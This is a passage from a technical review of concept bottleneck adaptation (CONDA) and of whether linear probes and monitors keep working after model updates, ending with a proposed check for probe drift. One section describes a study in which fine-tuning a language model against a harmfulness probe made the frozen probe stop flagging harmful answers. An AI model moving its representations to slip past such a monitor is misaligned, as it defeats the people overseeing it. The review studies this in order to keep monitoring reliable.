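where D̄_i is the average of D_y(x_i) over the other K − 1 classes and C_s is the original bank. The first term falls as each picture's scores move towards those of its own class and away from the others. The second adds up the squared changes in all the entries of the bank. Turning one concept vector through a right angle, with its length unchanged, adds 2λ.

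In the second step, CONDA freezes the vectors and refits the head so its predictions match the pseudo-labels. A penalty pushes many of the head's weights towards zero, so each class depends on a few concepts, which makes the head easier to interpret.

The third step adds a few new concept vectors, often five, with their own head. The system adds this head's class scores to the first head's. It trains the new vectors on the pseudo-labels and penalises their cosine similarity to the existing vectors and to each other. Another term rewards vectors that closely match the pictures they score highest.

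Because the overlap penalty uses the signed cosine, it misses redundant vectors that point in opposite directions. A new vector exactly opposite to "water" has a similarity of −1 to it, the lowest possible value, but its score is just the "water" score with the sign reversed, so it adds no information.

### References that the update cannot change

The pseudo-labels come from two classifiers outside the bottleneck. One is the foundation model's zero-shot text classifier, which matches images to class descriptions and needs no training on the task. The other is a linear classifier trained on labelled source data. CONDA uses the prediction from whichever classifier is more confident.

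Both classifiers are fixed and use the frozen encoder's output, so a bad update cannot corrupt the next pseudo-labels, whereas in Tent it can. This also means the stored class averages can help detect a flipped concept vector. Flipping the "water" vector, for example, doesn't change CONDA's pseudo-labels, so the alignment loss rises if most of them are right. Averages built on a model's own pseudo-labels can miss such a flip.

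Some changes can still leave the alignment term unchanged. Suppose "webbed feet" and "flat bill" have the same averages and spreads in every class, and the same correlations with the other concepts. The system could swap their vectors without changing the term, and only the penalty on movement would discourage the swap.

Freezing the encoder also protects anyone who reads its features directly, because only the concept bank and the head can drift. A probe trained before deployment still gives the same output for the same image, and engineers can restore the original concept bank at any time.

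### Gains and losses

Choi and colleagues tested five shifts. The CIFAR streams contain the usual 15 corruptions. In Waterbirds, the deployment pictures reverse the usual pairing, so waterbirds appear on land and landbirds on water. In Metashift, cats and dogs appear on shelves instead of in their usual surroundings, such as sofas and benches. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from a new hospital. The table gives accuracy averaged over classes.

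| Stream | Zero-shot classifier | Source-trained linear classifier | Yuksekgonul bottleneck, before and after CONDA | Yeh bottleneck, before and after CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6%, 84.4% | 89.8%, 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5%, 53.9% | 72.3%, 70.8% |
| Waterbirds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0%, 60.7% | 45.0%, 61.1% |
| Metashift | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5%, 93.7% | 90.5%, 93.8% |
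| Camelyon17 | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7%, 91.2% | 95.0%, 92.5% |

The Oikarinen bottleneck gained on all five streams, including a rise from 46.2% to 62.7% on Waterbirds.

In most rows, adaptation brings the bottleneck's accuracy close to that of the better of the two classifiers that supply its pseudo-labels. This explains both the gains and the losses. The Yeh bottleneck lost accuracy on the three streams where it had started ahead of both classifiers, and Choi and colleagues give the same explanation.

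The Waterbirds gain of almost 29 points is the largest, but the task has only two classes and the unadapted model did worse than chance. Reversing all its answers would have given 68.0%, more than CONDA achieved, though nobody would know to do this without labels. The concept scores therefore still contained useful information, but the old head tended to map them to the wrong class.

Choi and colleagues also replaced the pseudo-labels with the true labels to estimate the best possible result. The Yuksekgonul bottleneck then reached 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on CIFAR-100-C. The CIFAR-100-C figure is suspiciously high, because the same bottleneck scored only 66.0% on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 pictures. CONDA adapts to each batch before predicting its labels, so the result probably shows how well the bottleneck can copy the labels it receives rather than how well it could recognise new pictures.

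Poor pseudo-labels can sharply reduce accuracy. With heavy noise added to Metashift, the zero-shot classifier was 70.5% accurate, and the first two steps of CONDA lowered the Yuksekgonul bottleneck's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%. The CIFAR tests use severity 2 out of 5 because the foundation model was too inaccurate at severity 5 to supply labels, so their results are not comparable with the severity-5 figures for Tent and SAR².

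Single steps sometimes did better than the whole method. On the CIFAR streams and Camelyon17, moving the concept vectors alone gave higher accuracy than all three steps together. On Waterbirds and Metashift, moving the vectors had little effect, while refitting the head alone matched or beat the full method. (This experiment used the Yeh bottleneck according to the paper's text, but the Yuksekgonul one according to the chart's caption.) Adding new vectors after the other two steps improved results by 0.6 points on Metashift and 0.4 on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

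This pattern is consistent with each step repairing a different failure, but a deployed system would need to recognise the kind of shift to choose the right step. Choi and colleagues also set λ separately for each stream, from 0.1 for CIFAR to 5 for Metashift.

### Does the "stripes" vector still mean stripes?

Concept-score alignment relies only on earlier scores, not on images labelled "striped". If zebras used to have a high "stripes" score, for example, it moves the vector until they have one again. This is a sensible way to preserve the meaning under noise, because noisy zebras still have stripes.

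When the concepts that accompany a class change, the same objective pulls concept vectors away from their named meanings. Suppose the encoder has one feature for water and one for land, and the "water" vector is (1, 0). In the source data, waterbirds have an average "water" score of 1 and landbirds 0, with equal spreads. In deployment the backgrounds are reversed, so waterbirds have the features (0.25, 0.75) and landbirds (0.75, 0.25). All the pseudo-labels are correct.

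The alignment term is now 2.2, because each bird's "water" score is closer to the stored average for the other class. Turning the vector to (0, 1) lowers the term to −2.2, but the "water" vector then detects land. This reassignment would improve the old head's accuracy.

The penalty on movement can prevent the full turn if λ is large enough. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for the full turn is only 0.2. At λ = 2.5, the value used for Waterbirds, the penalty is 5, which is more than the 4.4 that the turn takes off the rest of the loss. However, a 45-degree turn still lowers the total loss from 2.2 to 1.5, and the resulting "water" vector responds equally to water and land.

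Nobody has shown that CONDA's vectors turn like this on real pictures, but its tests of λ are consistent with the risk. When Choi and colleagues used only the first step on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worse of the two classes fell almost to zero for λ below 1. With all three steps, accuracy hardly depended on λ. They present this as a strength, but it also means that the other steps can compensate for vectors that have moved, so accuracy is a poor measure of how far they moved. The paper doesn't report the angle between each original vector and its adapted version, which would be easy to compute.

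CONDA's evidence about what its vectors mean comes from automatic captions. To name a vector, the system calculates the vector's score for every test picture. It then uses a smaller CLIP model to score how well each candidate word fits every picture. The vector gets the word whose scores have the highest cosine similarity to its own, if that similarity is above 0.8.

On Waterbirds, three of the five new vectors received the captions "feathers", "wings" and "beak". The original bank had no concepts for parts of a bird, so these would be useful additions if the captions are right. But the procedure is a weak test of whether they are right, because the candidate captions were limited to the existing concepts and to words that a general knowledge graph links to "bird", "water" and "land". A vector that responded to blur could not be captioned correctly unless "blur" were on that list.

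The threshold of 0.8 is also easy to pass when all the values are positive. Suppose a word's fit to four pictures is 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, and a vector's scores for the same pictures are 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. The vector ranks the pictures in the opposite order, but the cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting the average from each list first would give a similarity of −1.

After adaptation, land concepts also began to count in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues describe this as a successful adjustment to the new correlations, similar to a person's corrections. The change suits pictures of waterbirds on land, but it replaces one unreliable background cue with another, which will cause errors when waterbirds are pictured on water again.

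Choi and colleagues report no comparison between the adapted vectors and human concept labels. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) state in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that their method, unlike CONDA, allows direct evaluation of concept learning.

### High accuracy with the wrong concepts

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), shows why such a comparison matters. On CIFAR-100, a bottleneck made of random vectors was almost as accurate as one with the same number of named concepts. Although random vectors have no meaning, the scores from enough of them preserve the information in the features. A newly fitted head can then recover that information, just as a refitted head can undo an invertible change of coordinates.

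The researchers then tested named concepts on synthetic pictures of shapes, where they knew each object's true colour, texture and form. They learned one concept bank from abstract patterns that looked unlike the task pictures. Its concept predictions were 98% accurate on the patterns but only 77% accurate on the task pictures. A head fitted to the bank's scores still classified every object correctly. When they used a head that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, classification accuracy fell to 21%.

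Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that accuracy can conceal wrong concepts. CONDA could have the same problem because its second step refits the head. However, they studied concept vectors that stay fixed after training, so their result doesn't show that CONDA's concepts are wrong.

Some concept names may be unreliable before adaptation starts. When the researchers built an Oikarinen bottleneck with concept labels from CLIP, its head was right 99% of the time, but its concept scores were right only 56% of the time. The test images were simple shapes on a white background, unlike the photographs that models like CLIP mostly learn from, so this result may overstate the problem for ordinary pictures.

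Consistent labelling errors did more harm than random ones. With a quarter of the true concept labels changed at random, concept accuracy was still 98%. At the best fit to the faulty labels, the gradient of the true loss is proportional to the average of

(faulty label − true label) × features

Random errors cancel out in this average, but errors linked to the features don't. The same applies to the head that CONDA refits. If the zero-shot classifier tends to label any bird among trees a landbird, a longer stream will reinforce that mistake.

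Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels from the new setting. Engineers train a classifier to distinguish the features of the pictures used to learn the concepts from those of the task pictures. If its error rate is ε, they compute 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. The correlation between this value and the actual errors in the concept scores was above 0.9. Because CONDA's encoder is frozen, engineers could apply the test to a deployment stream if they kept the features of the original concept examples. A high value would indicate that concept names might no longer fit, but not which ones.

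### Keeping the names fixed

Xu and colleagues' method, CUDA, trains on source pictures with class labels and human concept labels, together with unlabelled pictures from the new setting. One network learns to predict from the concept features which setting a picture came from, and the encoder learns to make this difficult. CUDA allows small differences between the two sets, so brown birds, for example, can make up 19% of one and 17% of the other. The labelled pictures keep each concept name tied to examples labelled by people while the encoder changes, but a system that no longer has its source data can't use this method.

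*Tree of Concepts* (2026), which deals with changing clinical data, keeps the vocabulary of concepts fixed and lets engineers update the head as the relation between concepts and outcomes changes. Its training loss uses outcome labels, so it doesn't solve the problem of adapting on unlabelled data. But CONDA's results suggest that keeping the concepts fixed and updating the head could also work with pseudo-labels. On Waterbirds and Metashift, refitting the head alone was about as accurate as the full method, so engineers could have kept the original concept vectors with little loss of accuracy.

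Stable concepts also matter when people correct a model's concept scores. In a concept bottleneck, an expert who sees that the model has missed the webbed feet can raise that score by hand, and the head then predicts again. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* finds that on unfamiliar inputs, such corrections don't improve the accuracy of current concept models as they should, and proposes MixCEM to fix this. Choi and colleagues did not test corrections after adaptation. If the "water" vector has turned towards land and the head has adjusted to it, an expert who enters the true value for water could make the prediction worse.

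## Do probes still read the same concept after an update?

Choi and colleagues did not report how far CONDA's concept vectors turned, and the angles alone would not have shown whether each vector still detected its named property. The same is true of any linear probe once the encoder beneath it changes. A linear probe consists of a direction p and a threshold, and it classifies the property as present when p·z is above the threshold. To check whether it still does so correctly, engineers need pictures that people have labelled for the property.

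With those pictures, they can run the old probe on the updated features and count its errors, which shows whether the monitor in service still works. They can also train a fresh probe on the updated features and test it on labelled pictures held back from its training. Its accuracy shows whether a linear probe can still read the property from the features. Finally, they can measure the angle between the old probe's direction and the fresh probe's, though this is the easiest of the three results to misread.

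### When the angle and the accuracy disagree

In the four-point example, suppose the old probe outputs "yes" when the first feature is above 0. The fresh probe uses the line that separates the two classes with the widest margin.

| Change to the features | Angle between old and fresh direction | Old probe | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the second feature with three times the first | 72° | 100% | 100% |
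| Add (3, 0) to every point | 0° | 50% | 100% |
| Swap the two features | 90° | 50% | 100% |
| Flip the sign of the first | 180° | 0% | 100% |
| Set the first feature to 0 | undefined | 50% | 50% |

The replacement moves the points to (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Both features now carry the property, and the fresh probe relies mostly on the second because it varies more. The old probe still works because the first feature has not changed. Engineers can see this agreement by comparing the two probes' scores instead of their directions. If q is the fresh direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the updated features, the correlation between the scores is

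pᵀΣq / √(pᵀΣp · qᵀΣq)

Here it is 1, although the cosine of the angle is only 0.32. A difference between two directions affects the scores only to the extent that the features vary along that difference.

Adding (3, 0) has the opposite effect. The directions are identical, but the threshold should now be 3 instead of 0, so the old probe outputs "yes" for every input.

After the swap, the old probe does no better than guessing. A newly trained probe would be perfect, but that doesn't help a car whose speed control is still connected to the old one.

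Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random picture with the property scores higher than a random picture without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the threshold. After the shift by (3, 0), the old probe's accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is still 1 because pictures with the property score 4 and the others score 2.

### Probe directions in a gorilla-recognition model

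Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, took all three measurements on a model that recognises individual western lowland gorillas. They fine-tuned DINOv3, a general image encoder, to place pictures of the same animal close together and pictures of different animals far apart. The training labels identified each animal but not its sex or age. At every layer, the researchers fitted one probe for sex to the original encoder and another to the fine-tuned one. They tested the probes on gorillas they had not used for fine-tuning or for fitting the probes.

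The cosine similarity between the two directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer (an angle of about 18 degrees) to 0.25 in the last (about 76 degrees). The two directions in the last layer were still related, since random directions in the encoder's 768-dimensional feature space would typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value.

Fresh probes worked about equally well on both encoders, with a peak AUROC of 0.91 for sex after fine-tuning. Probes moved from one encoder to the other also worked well in most layers, but less well near the output. Results for age were similar, except that in the middle layers the probes transferred better in one direction than the other.

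A monitor attached to a middle layer would therefore probably have kept ranking pictures correctly, while one attached to the last layer would have needed refitting. We can't tell whether the old thresholds would still have been right, because the transfer scores are AUROCs, which measure only ranking.

The direction also depends on how researchers fit the probe. When Nolting and colleagues used the difference between the average features of males and females as the direction, AUROC peaked at 0.77 instead of 0.91. Engineers who measure the angle between two probes should fit both by the same method, or the angle will partly reflect the difference between methods.

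Even an accurate fresh probe may detect something other than the named property. In pictures of females nursing an infant, the parts that contributed most to the answer of a probe for sex often included the infant. If an update made infants easier to detect, a fresh probe might be more accurate on such pictures without detecting sex any better.

The three measurements also can't show whether the model uses the property. To test this, the researchers shifted each picture's features along the sex direction in a middle layer. The model's closest match, chosen from other gorillas, switched from the same sex to the opposite sex for 24% of pictures, compared with less than 4% for random directions. They tested only the fine-tuned model, so the result shows that the model uses the direction, but not whether fine-tuning changed how much the model uses it.

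### A frozen probe with an outdated threshold

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows the threshold problem in language models. The researchers fine-tuned the models so that a harmfulness probe would score the models' answers lower. The probe computes w·h + b from the model's internal features h and flags harm when the result is above 0.

The frozen probe's average scores fell for both harmful and harmless answers, until even the harmful average was below 0. In Llama 3 8B, the features of both groups moved together in the direction opposite to the probe's weight vector w over the first five training steps, until the probe flagged no harmful answers. The two groups remained separable throughout.

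If an update moves every representation h by −cw, every probe score falls by c‖w‖². Suppose the probe flags scores above 0, harmful answers average 1, harmless ones average −1, and every score falls by 2. The averages become −1 and −3, so the gap between the groups is unchanged, but the probe no longer flags the typical harmful answer. Raising the probe's bias b by 2 would restore every original score.

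Newly trained probes showed that the models still encoded the information after this training. Probe AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.90 for Llama and stayed at 0.88 for Mistral 7B. These figures come from the best layer in each model, so probes on the layer a monitor uses may do worse.

In separate runs, the researchers refitted the probe after every update to the model. The refitted directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees from the original, and the property remained detectable. However, some later layers became harder to monitor when the researchers trained each new probe from scratch. The size of the rotation is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary fine-tuning, because the model was being trained against each new probe.

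Test-time adaptation does not train against a probe, so it puts no comparable pressure on features to cross a particular threshold, but they can still shift in this way. For example, if a probe reads the output of the last normalisation layer, any change Tent makes to that layer's shift parameters adds the same vector to every picture's features.

### Small drift in Capsule Lens

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) track the average direction of a concept's examples instead of a probe. They scale the feature vector of each picture containing the concept to length 1, average these vectors, and rescale the average to length 1 to get the concept's axis. Its drift is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the axes before and after training.

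Researchers used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to answer questions about pictures. Almost all the drift occurred in the last layer, layer 27, where the axes of individual concepts moved by a cosine distance of 0.018 to 0.033, or about 11 to 15 degrees. When the researchers trained a CLIP model from scratch, concept axes in the last block moved by a cosine distance of about 0.65 to 0.87 between the tenth epoch and the end of training.

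Part of any measured drift can come from the choice of examples. Tang and colleagues fitted two axes for the same concept in the same model, using separate sets of 50 pictures, and found an average distance of 0.0141 between the axes. They suggest using such values as a reference scale. By that standard, the drift under PPO was about 1.3 to 2.3 times what changing the pictures alone would produce.

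That comparison may understate how certain the drift is. If the researchers used the same pictures before and after training, much of the sampling error would cancel. Another of their experiments suggests that they reused examples, because the average drift after reinforcement learning on mathematics was below 0.000007 at every layer, which would be very unlikely with new examples each time. So the drift under PPO was probably real but small.

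A probe can fail even when the axis drifts only slightly, because the axis describes where pictures with the concept lie, not what separates them from the rest. Suppose pictures with stripes have the features (10, 1) and pictures without stripes have (10, −1). A probe that checks the sign of the second feature is always right. If an update flips that sign, the probe is always wrong. But because the large first feature hasn't changed, the axis has moved by a cosine distance of only 0.020, which is within the range measured under PPO.

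Nothing suggests that such flips happened in Qwen2-VL, but the axes could not rule them out. The concepts were also barely separated to begin with. For each concept, the researchers marked out a region around its axis that covered the example pictures. In the language part of the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, a picture inside a concept's region contained that concept only 50.7% of the time, against 50% by chance.

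A single axis can also miss changes in how a concept's examples are arranged. In one CLIP layer, pictures with stripes formed two clusters at different angles from their shared axis. In the mathematics experiment, the features for "minute" as a unit of time moved closer together late in training while their axis barely moved. Their largest cosine distance from the axis fell from 0.711 to 0.594.

### Features that change after the outputs have settled

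When you measure also matters. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers to predict sequences from an artificial grammar. In their main experiment, the grammar could write each hidden symbol in six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three.

The models soon stopped producing the three deleted forms, but their features still represented what those forms meant for a long time. At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a new probe on the forms still in use to identify the hidden symbol, then tested it on the deleted forms. The probes' accuracy stayed close to 100% long after the outputs had changed, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

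Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to how weight updates accumulate. With Adam, the optimiser they used, each step is roughly the learning rate η in size, whatever the size of the gradient. If successive steps go in the same direction, t steps move a weight by about ηt, so the number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and move the weight by about η√t, so the number needed is proportional to 1/η².

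Across three learning rates η, the time until the outputs changed scaled as 1/η, and the time until the features changed scaled as 1/η². This is consistent with the training signal changing the outputs and accumulated noise later damaging the features. A further test removed the penalty on any token that was already sufficiently unlikely. The models then stopped reducing their use of the deleted forms, but their features deteriorated on the same schedule as before.

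If the same mechanism operates in an adapting image classifier, weeks of stable accuracy would be weak evidence that its features were stable. Reducing the learning rate by a factor of ten would slow useful adaptation tenfold and this kind of drift a hundredfold. These are extrapolations, since the experiments involved only language models. A transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English showed a similar delay. It stopped producing French in under 100 steps, and its French features deteriorated only after that. Two open models for writing code showed a similar separation in limited cases.

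They also tested pulling the weights towards their original values at every step, which has the same form as ROID's mixing of old and current weights. A strong enough pull kept the probe's accuracy close to 100% throughout the run without slowing the change in outputs, while a weak pull only delayed the decline. Strong ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, made the features deteriorate sooner. The result supports weight anchors with a measurement of the features rather than of task accuracy.

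However, the researchers did not keep an old probe or measure any angles, and they used the best result from any layer. Their results show that the information survived somewhere in the network, but not that a monitor installed before fine-tuning would have kept working.

### How far the results apply to label-free adaptation

None of these four studies adapts a model to a stream of unlabelled data in deployment. The gorilla model learned from identity labels, Qwen2-VL learned from rewards, and the models trained against harmfulness probes learned from the probes' scores. The grammar experiments needed no human labels, but the researchers chose the training sequences, whereas a model in a car driving through fog would have to adapt to whatever images the camera records.

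The effects may therefore be quite different in size under Tent or SAR², which also change far fewer weights than most fine-tuning does. But the reasons the measurements can disagree come from the geometry of linear probes, so they apply whatever training signal causes the update.

Researchers could test this directly with ImageNet-C, because a label for "stripes" on a clean picture is still valid for the corrupted version. They could fit concept probes to the frozen encoder, run an adaptation method on a long stream, and take all three measurements at regular intervals. The adaptation method would never see the concept labels.

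### A proposed check with a fixed labelled set

The same measurements suggest a practical check for a deployed system, but none of the four studies tests it. The study of harmfulness probes comes closest, because its researchers refitted probes to the same labelled answers while the model changed, but they used the refitted probes to train the model.

Before deployment, engineers would label perhaps 400 pictures for each property they monitor, half with the property and half without. They would use 200 to train fresh probes and the other 200 to test probes. The system would never adapt on these pictures. At fixed intervals, it would pass them through the current encoder without updating any weights, test the old probe, and train and test a fresh one. If the system resets its weights on a schedule, it is best to check just before a reset, when drift has had the longest to build up.

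A small, varied training set could be enough. Nolting and colleagues trained probes for sex on one picture of each of 46 gorillas, and the probes still strongly separated males from females in the middle and later layers. Probes need to be tested on separate pictures, because a linear probe with 768 features and 200 training pictures can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

Engineers would choose a response by comparing the results with those from the original encoder on the same pictures:

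| Old probe | Fresh probe | Response |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as before | As accurate as before | Continue |
| Less accurate, but AUROC unchanged | As accurate as before | Correct the threshold |
| Less accurate, with lower AUROC | As accurate as before | Replace the old probe with the fresh one |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | Restore the last weights that passed |
| As accurate as before | Less accurate | Train the fresh probe on more pictures |

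The last case points to a problem with the fresh probe, because the old probe's success shows that a linear probe can still detect the property. The angle isn't in the table. Engineers could record it as a sign that something has changed, but they can't use it to choose a response. If they restore old weights, they also need to restore the probe and threshold used with those weights.

The rule should allow for chance. Suppose the old probe originally classified 180 of the 200 test pictures correctly and now classifies 168 correctly, because 16 answers became wrong and 4 became right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least 16 of the 20 would be for the worse only 0.6% of the time, so this result in a single check is good evidence of real damage. Over 100 independent checks, however, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be about 45%. Engineers could require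 two failures in a row before restoring old weights, unless the drop is severe.

The set also needs examples in which features that usually appear together appear separately. If every vehicle in it has lit lamps, a fresh probe for vehicles may learn to detect lamps instead, and it will still pass the check. Including unlit vehicles, and lit lamps with no vehicle, would reveal the error.

A network with batch normalisation will normalise the stored pictures with their own averages and spreads if the system processes them as a separate batch. Their features may then look less degraded than those of foggy pictures in the stream. Engineers would have to run the check with the stream's current averages and spreads, or choose a network that normalises each picture separately.

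To test the probes in fog too, engineers could add artificial fog to copies of the labelled examples, keep the same labels, and report the results for each condition separately. They could also train the fresh probe on the foggy copies and test it on the clear ones, much as Luo and colleagues trained on the forms in use and tested on the deleted ones. Real fog may differ from artificial fog, so people would occasionally need to label a small sample from the stream.
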